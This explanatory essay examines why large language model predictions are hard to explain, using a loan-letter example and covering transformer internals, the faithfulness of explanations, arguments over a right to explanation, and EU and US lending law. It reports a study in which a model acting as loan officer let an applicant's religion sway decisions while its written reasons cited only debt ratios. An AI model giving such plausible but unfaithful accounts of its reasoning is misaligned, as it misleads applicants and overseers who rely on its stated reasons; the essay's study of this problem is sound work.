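# Why the predictions of large language models are hard to explain, and why explainable-by-design models often cannot replace them

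## What does it mean to explain a language model's prediction?

A large language model is a neural network with billions of parameters (adjustable numbers) that developers train on large amounts of text to predict missing or next words. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, which can also screen a CV or read a loan request. Explaining a model's prediction means saying what in the input, and what in the model, produced the output. For some older statistical models, the explanation is a short list of the facts that counted and how much each one counted. Nobody can yet produce such a list for a large language model and be sure it is right.

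### From text to the next token

A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model looks up a list of numbers for each token and passes these lists through a stack of layers. The list that represents a token and its context at a given layer is called the token's hidden state. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes how each layer adds to the hidden state twice. Components called attention heads first bring in information from earlier tokens, so "bank" after "river" ends up with different numbers from "bank" after "savings". A feed-forward block then transforms the result for each token separately.

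After the last layer, the model multiplies the final token's hidden state by a large matrix to get one raw score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. The probability of token i is e^(zᵢ) divided by the sum of e^(zⱼ) over all tokens j, where zᵢ is the logit of token i. The software draws one token from these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the computation for the next one.

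The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that has 250 billion parameters and uses 15 billion of them for any one token. The model has 48 layers, hidden states of 4,096 numbers and a vocabulary of 196,608 tokens. For a letter of 300 tokens, it therefore computes about 59 million numbers in hidden states alone before it produces the first token of the reply.

Because the software draws the token, the same question can get different replies. Setting the "temperature" to zero makes the software always take the most probable token, but Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that even then, commercially served models vary from run to run. Rounding is part of the cause. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that small rounding differences in early tokens can grow into different reasoning and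 a different answer, and that changing the number of graphics processors is enough to cause this.

### A token, a class or a whole answer

The smallest thing one might want to explain is a single predicted token. The model assigns the token a logit or a probability, and an explanation has to account for that number.

Now suppose the model is used as a classifier and told to answer "approve" or "refuse". We can ignore the rest of the vocabulary and compare two logits. The softmax then gives "refuse" a probability of 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z is now the logit of "refuse" minus the logit of "approve". Explaining why the model refused rather than approved is different from explaining why it produced the token "refuse", since "decline" would have put the applicant in the same class. If a phrase in the letter made "refuse" more likely at the expense of "decline", it helps explain the token but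 not the class.

A whole answer, such as three paragraphs on why the bank can't lend, doesn't come with a single number to explain. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2024) uses "scalarizers", functions that map text to a number. If the logits are available, the method takes the average log probability of the answer's tokens and measures how it changes when parts of the input change. If the model returns only text, the method measures how similar the new answer is to the old one. The choice of scalarizer matters because two letters to an applicant may be very similar overall but differ in the one word she cares about. Another method is to explain every output word separately and add up the scores. But *Usable XAI* (2024), a survey of such methods, notes that scores for different output words are not directly comparable, and that words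 like "the" and "is" often get much larger scores than the nouns and verbs that carry the meaning.

Explaining a prediction also requires choosing which answer to explain, because a model can give different answers to the same prompt. Many current models write reasoning text, called a chain of thought, before they answer. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) argue that a single sample of this text is not enough evidence for an explanation, because the model defines a distribution of possible reasonings. In one experiment they ran Qwen3-8B, a small open model, 100 times on each of a set of hiring prompts and kept eight prompts on which its answer varied between runs. On those eight it recommended an interview in 46% of runs on average. A candidate rejected in one of these runs can sensibly ask why the model rejects slightly more often than it recommends an interview,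 but part of the reason it rejected her in that particular run is random sampling.

### What an exact explanation looks like

Now take a model that anyone can check with a pencil. An imaginary lender scores applicants on two facts:

z = −1 + 0.9 × missed payments − 0.2 × years in job

It turns z into a probability of refusal with 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), the same function as in the two-word case above. Statisticians call this a logistic regression, and Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, gives it as his example of a credit-scoring model that a person with some training can understand directly. Here are two applicants, alike except for one missed payment:

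| | Two missed payments, four years in job | One missed payment, four years in job |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Missed payments | +1.8 | +0.9 |
| Years in job | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| Score z | 0 | −0.9 |
| Probability of refusal | 50% | about 29% |

For the applicant with two missed payments, "missed payments +1.8, years in job −0.8" is an exact explanation, because these contributions and the constant add up to the score. Each contribution comes from one named fact, and changing that fact leaves the other contribution the same, so we can also use the list to work out how a change would affect the prediction. Either one fewer missed payment or another four and a half years in the job would lower the probability to 29%.

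Even this list depends on whom we compare the applicant with. The −0.8 compares him with somebody who started work today. If we compare him instead with a customer who has one missed payment and six years in the job, the same formula gives +0.9 for the missed payments and +0.4 for the job, so his four years now count against him. Both lists are correct. Researchers call the input used for comparison the baseline, and here it is at least easy to state. The list doesn't show why the weight on missed payments is 0.9, or whether it should be. To find out, we would have to look at the data behind the formula and at the lender's policy.

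### The same applicant writes a letter

Suppose the applicant writes this instead of filling in a form: "I missed two payments last spring, while my daughter was in hospital. I have been with the same firm for four years and would like to borrow 6,000 to replace my car." A language model reads this and answers "refuse". There is a z here too, the gap between the two logits, but we don't have the list.

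Ferrando and colleagues show that a language model's score, or logit, can be broken into a sum of contributions from every attention head, every feed-forward block and the last token's initial list of numbers, if the network's normalising steps are treated as fixed factors. In a model with Solar Open 2's dimensions, which include 64 attention heads per layer, that makes 3,121 terms. They add up just as +1.8 and −0.8 do, but they correspond to parts of the network rather than to facts such as "missed payments". The two-thousandth term, for example, belongs to a head in layer 32, and its size depends on how the 31 layers below it have processed every word of the letter.

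The words also have no fixed weights. "Two" counts against the applicant only because it appears in the phrase "missed two payments". His daughter's hospital stay might excuse the missed payments or suggest that he will miss more. The letter also contains information that the form didn't collect, such as his spelling, his tone, and the name at the bottom. These details can affect the language model's prediction but not the formula's result, because the formula has no terms for them.

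With access to the parameters, one could print every multiplication that led to "refuse". The printout would be complete and correct, but it wouldn't help anyone understand the prediction. One could also delete the sentence about the missed payments and run the model again. This is a sensible experiment, but it measures the model's response to a different letter. Most of the difficulty is in turning such measurements into a list that deserves as much trust as the lender's.

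### Faithful and plausible

Someone might explain a prediction by saying that the model refused because of the two missed payments. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes two qualities of such an explanation. It is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction. The explanation about missed payments would be plausible even if the network had reached its prediction in some other way, but then it would not be faithful.

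Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation to be the model's real reasoning. They write that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because the judge has no reason to doubt it. The worry is more pressing with language models because they write explanations themselves, and write them well. Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024) argue in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* that training on human text and human feedback favours explanations that follow the forms of human reasoning, but does not guarantee that they match the model's computation.

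Faithfulness comes in degrees. An explanation shorter than the computation leaves something out, so Jacovi and Goldberg expect that a strictly faithful one will probably never be found for a complex model. They prefer to ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given use and kind of input. That seems the right standard for language models, although applying it depends on tests of faithfulness, which have their own problems.

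There are two ways to seek a faithful explanation. One is post-hoc explanation, which is done after training on a model that wasn't built to be explained. Every method one might try on the loan letter is post-hoc. The other is to use a model that is explainable by design, or interpretable, like the lender's formula, whose own form supplies the explanation. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has argued for using interpretable models from the start. Jacovi and Goldberg warn that "inherently interpretable" is a claim that needs checking like any other. For example, researchers had described attention, the mechanism by which a model brings in information from other tokens, as inherently interpretable, but later experiments cast doubt on whether its weights show what drove a prediction.

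*Explainability for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2023) calls an explanation of one prediction local and an explanation of the whole model global. The lender gets both from one formula. The weights hold for every applicant, and multiplying them by one applicant's facts gives each fact's contribution in his case. In more complex models, the local and global explanations can differ. Górski imagines a system that gives income half the weight overall, while credit history decides a particular case. An applicant who hears only the overall weights would misunderstand why she was refused. With a language model, a good explanation for one letter may not apply to the next letter at all.

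### Explaining the model and justifying the decision

People who ask "why was I refused?" often want to know whether the refusal was right. That calls for a justification. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) adopts a definition in which a justification says why a decision is good, without necessarily describing how it was made. "Our policy is to refuse applicants with two missed payments in the past year" could justify the refusal even if the model had never detected the missed payments.

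The distinction between describing how a system reached a conclusion and arguing for that conclusion is older than language models. The first expert systems, programs that applied hand-written rules, explained a conclusion by putting the rules into words. According to the literature review *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), these explanations proved inadequate, and developers began to add arguments for the decision. Researchers credited those arguments with better adoption of the systems. The review also warns against relying on them too much, because they can turn into persuasion.

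Górski still thinks that justification serves consumers better. He points out that we expect a judge to argue from the facts and the law, not to report how her neurons fired, whatever intuition or mood may have led her to the verdict. In his view, a bank owes its customers the same kind of argument. It can't just cite a credit score, as a court can't just say that an expert has decided the case. This is a persuasive account of what makes a refusal acceptable, but a justification doesn't tell us what caused the model's prediction. An experiment with loan applications shows how much the justification and the cause can differ.

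In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) had language models act as loan officers and judge pairs of synthetic loan applications that differed in a single respect. In one pair, the only difference was a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, refused one version and approved the other. In its written reasons, it cited the same debt-to-income ratio both times and never mentioned religion. It called the ratio an insurmountable concern when it refused the loan, but said the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed it when it approved the loan.

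A single pair like this proves little, because the model answered each version only once and might have answered differently even if the application had not changed. But across 2,500 applications, the model approved the versions with a minority religion 3.7 percentage points more often, a difference that would almost never arise by chance. It cited religion as a reason in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision flipped. The effect is small, but a careful loan officer might have signed either of the two written justifications, and an applicant who received one could not have known that the sentence about religion made any difference.

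## Why do people want these predictions explained?

Suppose the applicant who wrote to the bank learns only that the answer is no. He can try another lender or complain, but he doesn't know what to complain about. The usual moral argument for explanations starts from his position. Other people want explanations for other reasons. A developer, for example, may want to find a fault. In *Making Sense of the Unsensible*, a survey of explanation for language models, Herrera (2025) adopts a list of six audiences that runs from developers to society at large.

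### Reasons a person can use

As part of a school reform that began in 2009, Washington, D.C. introduced a model called IMPACT to identify poorly performing teachers, and used its results to help decide whom to fire. The model was complex and proprietary, and teachers who lost their jobs couldn't find anyone to tell them why. In *The Right to Explanation*, Vredenburgh (2022) uses this case to argue that people have a right to explanations from institutions that they can't realistically avoid and that hold power over their prospects.

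She bases the right on what she calls informed self-advocacy. People need to be able to influence the rules they live under, plan around them, and hold someone to account when an institution applies them wrongly or unfairly. On the theory of rights she adopts, the interest in self-advocacy supports a right only if it is important and under threat, if explanations protect it better than the alternatives, and if the burden on everyone else is tolerable.

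The loan letter fits her argument well. An applicant who is refused without a reason can only guess why. If the bank tells him that it refuses anyone who missed two payments in the past year, he can check whether its records are right, wait until the missed payments are more than a year old, or argue that the rule should make an exception for a parent with a child in hospital.

A rejected job applicant may need an explanation to recognise and challenge unfair treatment. Vredenburgh considers the objection that applicants need evidence of unfairness more than an explanation, using the case of Kyle Behm, who has bipolar disorder and failed to get a series of low-skill jobs in 2012 and 2013 after taking personality tests. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result. His father, a retired lawyer, recognised this as possible discrimination and filed a complaint. Most applicants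 don't have a lawyer for a father. Someone who learns that she was rejected because of her credit score is unlikely to know that the employer took the score as a sign of trustworthiness, or that the score may be a poor sign of it. To argue with the employer, she needs to know why it thinks the score matters.

Vredenburgh defends a right to a general description of the rules and the reasons for them, but not to an account of what happened inside the model. She also asks for free experts who can help people use that description. Her example is an Australian government system for detecting overpaid welfare benefits. It treated yearly income as if it had been earned evenly over the year, so it sent mistaken debt notices to people with seasonal or irregular work. Once campaigners had publicised the method, people could correct their notices without knowing exactly how the system had produced each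 one.

This is harder with a language model, because there is no comparable method to publish. Vredenburgh suggests building a simpler model that imitates the complex one and has readable rules, and she thinks such explanations take little effort to produce. That may be fair for many scoring systems, but it seems optimistic for a model that reads letters. She accepts that some simplified models will be inaccurate and may give people a false sense of understanding. Where the stakes are high and the decision concerns a harm or an entitlement, she would rule out procedures whose rules people have no chance to learn. Credit is one of her examples of something the law can treat as an entitlement. If we accept this, the bank shouldn't let the model decide based on the letter unless the bank can state the rule.

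The bank could write down a rule and tell the model to apply it. The applicant would know the rule, but not whether the model had followed it. He might not be able to find out from the model's stated reasons, as the loan experiment by Arcuschin and colleagues showed. Vredenburgh's remedy for hidden unfairness is to look for statistical patterns across many decisions and demand a justification for any troubling ones. That would probably work here, since Arcuschin and colleagues found the effect of religion by looking for such patterns, but the applicant would depend on somebody else to run the test.

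### What powerful institutions owe

Explanations can also give an institution more power. In *Beyond Transparency*, Pamuk makes this case against counterfactual explanations, which tell people what would have to change for the decision to go the other way. An immigration office might tell an applicant that he needs more money in the bank. This is useful, but he has to take it on trust, because he doesn't learn the reasons behind the decision or whether the procedure is reliable. Several changes would usually work, and whoever chooses which one to mention can steer his behaviour.

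Pamuk's strongest example is child protection, where some authorities use algorithms to estimate the risk that a child will come to harm at home. Suppose parents learned from such a system that they could keep their child if they moved house or started mental health treatment. They would have little choice but to comply, even if the advice made no sense to them.

The loan has lower stakes but the same problem. Under the lender's formula, either one fewer missed payment or more years in the job would improve the applicant's chances. He can't undo a missed payment, so a helpful bank might mention only the job, and he might then stay for years with an employer he would rather leave. The formula at least lets him compare the options. If the advice came from a language model, he couldn't be sure that the same change would work in his next letter.

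Pamuk proposes that governments instead justify the system as a whole, in terms the public can follow and by standards settled through politics. People could then challenge how the system distributes benefits and burdens, and know whom to hold responsible. The philosopher Seth Lazar similarly argues that governing power has to be publicly knowable and open to challenge, and MINT Research's summary of his paper adds that opaque systems may make this impossible. Both arguments are mainly about governments and others who govern. It isn't obvious that a private bank exercises governing power when it decides on a car loan, particularly if the borrower can go to other lenders. Kim and Routledge's (2021) argument in *Why a Right to an Explanation of Algorithmic Decision-Making Should Exist* fits a bank better, because it starts from the trust between a business and the people it deals with.

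A justification of the whole system does not answer the applicant's question. He might learn from it that the bank uses a language model to read letters, how often it refuses people like him, and who approved the system. He would still need another way to find out whether his refusal was a mistake.

### The case against a right to explanation

Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone worked out how it relieves pain. The philosopher Alex London argued in 2019 that medicine often has good evidence that a treatment helps but little understanding of why. He concluded that hospitals shouldn't prefer an explainable system to a more accurate one in fields where doctors don't understand the underlying causes. His reason, quoted in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (Buijsman, 2026), is that a less accurate system can leave diseases undiagnosed or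 expose patients to unnecessary tests.

This is a serious argument, and it also applies to lending. If the language model predicts repayment better than the formula, it could approve people whom the formula wrongly refuses, and an explanation of the refusal would be little comfort to them. According to Buijsman, other philosophers have extended the argument to discrimination. Maya Krishnan, for instance, thinks we can detect and correct bias by looking at how outcomes are distributed, without explaining the model.

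But the comparison with medicine is weaker for loans. Researchers can give a drug to one group and a placebo to another, then see who recovers. A bank normally sees repayments only from people it approved, so it cannot directly find out which of the refused applicants would have paid. A patient and doctor also want the same outcome, whereas an accurate lending model mainly protects the lender, and the person it refuses goes without the loan. So even if London is right about diagnosis, the applicant with the letter has reason to ask for more than an accuracy figure.

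In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) say they think critics often hold machines to a higher standard than people. Like Górski, they point out that we don't ask people to explain the workings of their brains. We accept reasons in terms of beliefs and aims, and they think we should expect a similar kind of explanation from machines. A human loan officer might be swayed by the applicant's spelling and sincerely put the refusal down to the missed payments. If we accept her explanation, it is unclear why we should demand a full account of a model's 250 billion parameters.

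They are right that nobody should demand this, and Vredenburgh doesn't. Her argument covers opaque bureaucracies as well as algorithms. But we still expect something of the loan officer. She can answer follow-up questions, and her manager can ask whether she would have refused the same letter without the spelling mistakes. We can ask a language model these questions too, but it is an open question whether its answers have anything to do with how it reached the decision. If there is a double standard, it comes partly from long experience of when people's reasons can be trusted.

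Some recent papers reject the right to an explanation more directly. Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, argue that for the most popular versions of the right, an explanation is unnecessary, impossible to obtain, or not the best way to get what people want from it. They accept that sometimes only an explanation would catch an unjustified decision, but think such cases are too rare and scattered to support a right. Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and The Right to Explanation*, argues that the explanations people have moral reasons to want are difficult or impossible to get from automated systems, and recommends judging the systems by their outcomes.

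The loan experiment gives these critics some support, since a comparison of outcomes revealed the effect of religion. But such a comparison doesn't help an applicant whose letter the model misread. The bank's overall figures might look good even if the model took "I missed two payments last spring" to mean that he was still behind. He could correct the mistake in one sentence if he knew about it. Only data can show how rare such cases are, and it seems risky to assume that they are very rare when a model reads free text.

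In a 2026 article in the Journal of Business Ethics, Cordasco and Véliz challenge Vredenburgh's argument. An explanation that serves self-advocacy has to be true, and outsiders have to be able to check it. They argue that this conflicts with accuracy when the decision-maker has to discover what matters in each case and can't set the criteria in advance, so a general demand for detailed explanations would lead to worse decisions. The lender's form avoids this conflict because the lender chose its two criteria beforehand. The letter comes closer to it, since the appeal of a language model is that it might pick up something relevant that no form covers, such as the hospital stay. Cordasco and Véliz still think that an institution sometimes owes a detailed explanation, on grounds of legality, fairness or trust. This exception is broad for a bank, because all three grounds can apply to a refused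 loan.

The sceptics weaken the claim that everyone is owed an explanation of every automated decision, but they do little to weaken the claim of someone who needs an explanation to correct a serious mistake about himself. Their stronger objection is that a right to an explanation is of little use if nobody can provide one.

### Why companies want explanations

Companies that use these models have more practical reasons to want them explained. For *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), Dhaini, Müller and colleagues interviewed 15 people between December 2023 and September 2024. All had experience explaining systems that process text. Ten worked in industry, in fields such as finance, software and cybersecurity, and five were university researchers.

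Most often, they wanted to justify a model's output to somebody else. One data scientist at a consultancy said that clients, such as doctors and patients, "fear" black-box models and need explanations to reassure them. Others wanted to find faults, because a model that makes strange decisions is easier to repair if one can see which words or training examples caused them. Seven of the 15, including people who had worked on finance, medical data and matching CVs to jobs, said explainability had been a main requirement in their work. For five it was an additional feature, and for three it was neither.

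Of the 15 interviewees, 11 said their explanation methods were not good enough for their purposes. Interviewees complained that the methods needed a lot of computing power and memory and could be too slow for systems that must answer people in real time. Their usual methods became infeasible with large language models. Interviewees also found it hard to tell a good explanation from a bad one, or to work out what new regulations required of them.

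Using models that are explainable by design would avoid some of these problems, but interviewees said that this often led to "a dip in performance", which the paper doesn't quantify. Many of them considered the problem most serious in medicine and law, where a system has to be both accurate and explainable. Buijsman cites several studies that found no clear trade-off between accuracy and explainability, so practitioners may be generalising from the systems they know.

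Fifteen interviews are too few to show how common any of these views is. The researchers contacted 94 people, and those who agreed to talk may care more about explanations than most. Many of the projects were also classification tasks with smaller models, and the interviews ended two years ago. Still, the interviewees used explanation methods in their work, and strikingly few were satisfied.

*LLMs for Explainable Business Decision-Making* (Cheng, Wang and Ghose, 2026) describes how a lender has all of these motives at once. An opaque model exposes the lender to regulatory penalties, and customers who think the lender treated them unfairly may leave. The lender's explanations also have two audiences. The loan officer who reviews the model's recommendation wants a precise account of the risk, while the applicant wants a polite, clear explanation of what to do next.

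Cheng and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B, to decide on mortgage applications and write both texts. With the prompt for loan officers, training raised its F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy on which 1 is perfect, from 0.723 to 0.897. GPT-5 scored 0.730. People acting as consumers preferred the trained model's explanations to the untrained model's, and found them clearer, fairer and more trustworthy.

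A bank should be careful about relying on these explanations, because the rewards used in training didn't measure whether an explanation reported what had caused the decision. They measured whether decisions were correct and, for the consumer texts, qualities such as readability and politeness. The researchers made the model write its reasoning and explanation before its decision, hoping to tie them together. Consumers preferred the resulting texts, which is evidence that the texts are plausible. But a polite, readable letter that gives the wrong reason would satisfy applicants while leaving them worse off than if the bank had admitted it didn't know.

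### Why companies keep models secret

Companies that sell language models have strong reasons to keep the models' inner workings secret. Vredenburgh notes that trade secrecy already kept the details of many older systems from the people they affected, and language models cost far more to develop. The leading developers mostly sell access over the internet without releasing the models' parameters. A bank that rents such a model can send it text and read the replies, but it can't examine the hidden states that produced them and may not get the logits either.

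Developers can also hide the reasoning text. When OpenAI released its o1 model in 2024, it showed users a summary of the chain of thought and withheld the original. It gave competitive advantage as one of its reasons, along with user experience and its wish to monitor the text. A competitor can train a cheaper model to imitate the outputs of an expensive one, and detailed reasoning is especially useful for this. But withholding the text from competitors also withholds it from a customer who wants to know why the model refused them a loan.

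The bank may also have its own reason to keep explanations secret. If it announced that the model is more lenient when a letter mentions a sick child, more applicants would mention one. Vredenburgh thinks that institutions can limit this sort of gaming by telling people what actually makes borrowers more likely to repay, so that they improve their finances rather than their letters. That works if the model's predictions depend on the same things. If they depend on phrasing, the gaming problem is a sign that the bank is using a bad criterion, and secrecy would only help keep that criterion in use.

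Secrecy also affects which explanations companies are willing to offer. Pamuk observes that people can produce counterfactual explanations without access to the model or its data. Such explanations are therefore convenient for a company that wants to explain its decisions and keep its secrets, whether or not they are what the applicant most needs.

### Do explanations improve people's decisions?

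Banks and hospitals often plan to have a person check the model's output. Whether a more accurate system leads to better outcomes, as London's argument assumes, depends on what that person does with its advice. Buijsman collects experiments in which people did badly with such advice. In one, by Schemmer and colleagues, participants judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive, then saw the answer of a system that was right 86% of the time. People without the system were right in 55.5% of cases, and people with it in 53.9%. When participants disagreed with the system, they kept their own answer 72% of the time.

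People can also trust a system too much. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua had 181 professional recruiters assess 44 job candidates with the help of an AI system. Recruiters given a system that was 85% accurate did worse than those given one that was 75% accurate, apparently because they put in less effort. Buijsman concludes that accuracy alone can't justify an opaque system, even for someone who cares only about outcomes. This seems right, but it doesn't follow that explanations would have helped the recruiters. Testing that would require experiments that vary the explanation.

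Two well-known studies from before people commonly used chatbots had discouraging results. One was *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021), a series of experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a simple model. The model used either two or eight facts about each apartment. Some participants saw its formula, and others saw only its predictions. Those who saw the two-fact formula were better at working out what the model would predict, but they didn't follow its advice more closely. People who could see a formula were also worse at noticing when the model had made a large mistake. The researchers suspected that the extra information had overloaded them.

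These explanations were exact, so the result casts doubt on the hope that the lender's formula would solve the problem. A loan officer who sees the list of contributions may check that they add up correctly and overlook that the applicant's case is unusual.

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021), people judged the sentiment of reviews and answered questions from a law school admission test with advice from an AI system that was about as accurate as they were. The advice improved their results, but adding explanations did not improve them further. Explanations made people more likely to accept the system's answer, whether it was right or wrong.

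Language models write much more fluent explanations than the systems in those studies, but a newer experiment suggests that the problem remains. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) had 308 people answer questions with help from a language model's responses. People relied on a response more when it included an explanation, whether the answer was right or wrong. They relied less on wrong answers when the response cited sources or its explanation contradicted itself.

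A loan officer who saw the model's two justifications from the religion experiment side by side could have noticed that they conflicted. But officers normally see one application at a time.

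## What explanations does the law require?

People who apply for a bank loan in the European Union or the United States often have a legal right to an explanation of the decision. Several of the main laws require a company to give the real reasons for a decision, though none requires it to describe a neural network's computation. A lender that relied on a language model may not know those reasons.

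| Rule | Who can expect an explanation | What it must contain | Status in late October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law (GDPR) | People subject to a fully automated decision with serious effects | Meaningful information about the logic involved | In force |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | People adversely affected by a decision based on a high-risk system's output | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Start date open to argument |
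| US lending law | Anyone refused credit | The specific, principal reasons | In force, but without the regulator's two circulars on AI |
| US bank regulators' guidance on models | Nobody outside the bank | Nothing owed to applicants | In force, but excludes generative AI |
| US law on clinical software | Clinicians, if the maker wants to avoid regulation as a medical device | The basis of each recommendation | In force, with new guidance |
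| Colorado's AI law | People refused a loan, a job, housing and so on | The system's role and, under draft rules, the principal reasons | Due to start on January 1, 2027 |

### Meaningful information about the logic

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main privacy law. Its Article 22 restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects, such as refusing someone a loan. A bank may still automate the decision if this is necessary for a contract with the applicant, if a law authorises it, or if the applicant explicitly consents. Under Articles 13 and 14, the bank has to tell people about such decisions when it obtains their data, and give them "meaningful information about the logic involved". Article 15 lets people request this information, which is more useful to someone who has been refused a loan because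 they can ask after the refusal.

A company might try to avoid Article 22 by having a person make the final decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union restricted this option in 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that sells scores to banks. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the Court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. Similar reasoning probably applies if a bank runs a language model itself and its loan officer approves nearly everything the model recommends, but the ruling doesn't settle this because SCHUFA was an outside agency.

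The SCHUFA judgment also left open how much a person can learn about the logic. The Court addressed this in February 2025, in the case of an Austrian customer who was refused a mobile phone contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her credit standing as too low. According to the Court's press release, CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), she is entitled to an explanation that enables her to understand and challenge the decision.

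In *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025), the CJEU held that neither a complex mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step is a sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation. A printout of every multiplication that led a language model to "refuse" would fail this test, even if it were accurate.

The company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, according to a passage quoted by the privacy blog datenschutz notizen. The word "actually" means that the explanation must be faithful to how the decision was made, so a plausible story about how lenders usually decide would not be enough. The explanation need only be a summary, not a full account of the computation.

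The Court suggested that a company might tell the person how much a change in her data would have changed the result. The imaginary lender from the first section can calculate this from its formula. A bank with a language model could edit the letter, run the model again and report what happened. The report would be true of the model's behaviour, but it is less clear that it would explain the principles the model applied, since nobody can state what those are. The Court was dealing with a credit score and had no reason to consider language models.

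### When the explanation is a trade secret

In Dun & Bradstreet's case, the Court also ruled that a company claiming its method is secret must take the matter to a data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's, as MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025) reports. Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria* describes this as an in camera procedure, in which the authority or judge can examine the protected information in private. The Court also found that the GDPR conflicts with an Austrian rule that normally denied people access where it would reveal a trade secret.

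So a bank in the EU can't withhold an explanation just by calling it confidential. The procedure works well when an explanation exists and somebody is keeping it secret. If the bank rents its language model, it may have little to show the judge beyond its instructions to the model and the model's replies. The developer could supply the model's parameters, but a judge wouldn't find the reason for the refusal in them.

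The rules on automated decisions may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments to EU digital law. It affects both AI and data rules, according to the law firm Baker Botts. The data part would reword Article 22 and make it easier for companies to automate decisions about contracts, even when a human could have made them. The AI part became law in July 2026. The data part is a separate bill, and there is no clear sign that it had become law by October 2026, so a bank should plan around Article 22 as it stands.

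### Does Article 86 of the AI Act apply yet?

The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds a right to an explanation that also covers partly automated decisions. When a company or public body bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, Article 86 lets the person affected ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Leaseurope, a trade association for the leasing industry, notes that systems for assessing people's creditworthiness count as high-risk. A loan applicant could therefore use Article 86 even if a loan officer made the decision herself after reading the model's advice. Article 86 doesn't apply where the GDPR already gives the applicant the same right.

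The bank could probably comply without knowing why the model produced its output. Suppose it tells the applicant in writing that a language model recommended refusal, that an officer read the letter and agreed, and that her main reason was the two missed payments. If true, this explanation describes the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The applicant still wouldn't know why the model recommended refusal or how much its recommendation influenced the officer.

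It is hard to say when this right begins, but on its face Article 86 has applied since August 2, 2026, the AI Act's general start date. The Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The Slovenian regulator AKOS gives December 2, 2027 as the new date for systems listed in Annex III of the Act, which include credit assessment. Other high-risk systems, mainly those in products such as machinery and medical devices, have until August 2, 2028. However, the Commission's proposed text, reproduced in William Fry's *EU Digital Omnibus Proposal Key AI Proposals* (2025), postponed only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, and SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* gives the same sections for the new dates. Article 86 is in Chapter IX.

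A bank could reply that Article 6, which makes a system high-risk, is in Section 1 of Chapter III. If Article 6 doesn't apply until December 2027, then arguably no credit system is legally high-risk before that date and Article 86 has nothing to apply to. An applicant could answer that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III. Both readings are reasonable, and a court will probably have to choose between them.

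### Specific reasons for refusing credit

American lending law is older and gives refused applicants a more direct right to an explanation. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) prohibits discrimination in lending and requires lenders to explain refusals, whether a person or a machine made the decision. Under its detailed rules, Regulation B, a lender normally has 30 days from receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses, it must either state its reasons or tell the applicant that he can ask for them. The lender must give its principal reasons, and they must be specific. Citing internal policy or saying that the applicant did not reach the qualifying score is not enough.

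According to the regulation's official commentary, the reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender actually considered, and the lender may not leave out a factor that was a principal reason. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, "length of employment" can be a sufficient reason on its own. The commentary also suggests that a list of more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. The law therefore requires much less than an exact list of how much each factor contributed.

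Choosing those factors takes care even for a simple formula. The commentary describes two acceptable methods for credit scores. One compares the applicant with people who only just passed, and the other with all applicants. Suppose the imaginary lender refuses people when its formula gives a probability of refusal of 50% or more, and the applicant has two missed payments and four years in his job. If those who only just pass average one missed payment and one year in the job, he does 0.9 worse than they do on missed payments and 0.6 better on employment, so his letter would give only the missed payments as a reason. If all applicants average one missed payment and six years in the job, he does 0.9 worse on missed payments and 0.4 worse on employment, so his letter could give both. The reasons again depend on the choice of baseline, and the law allows either one.

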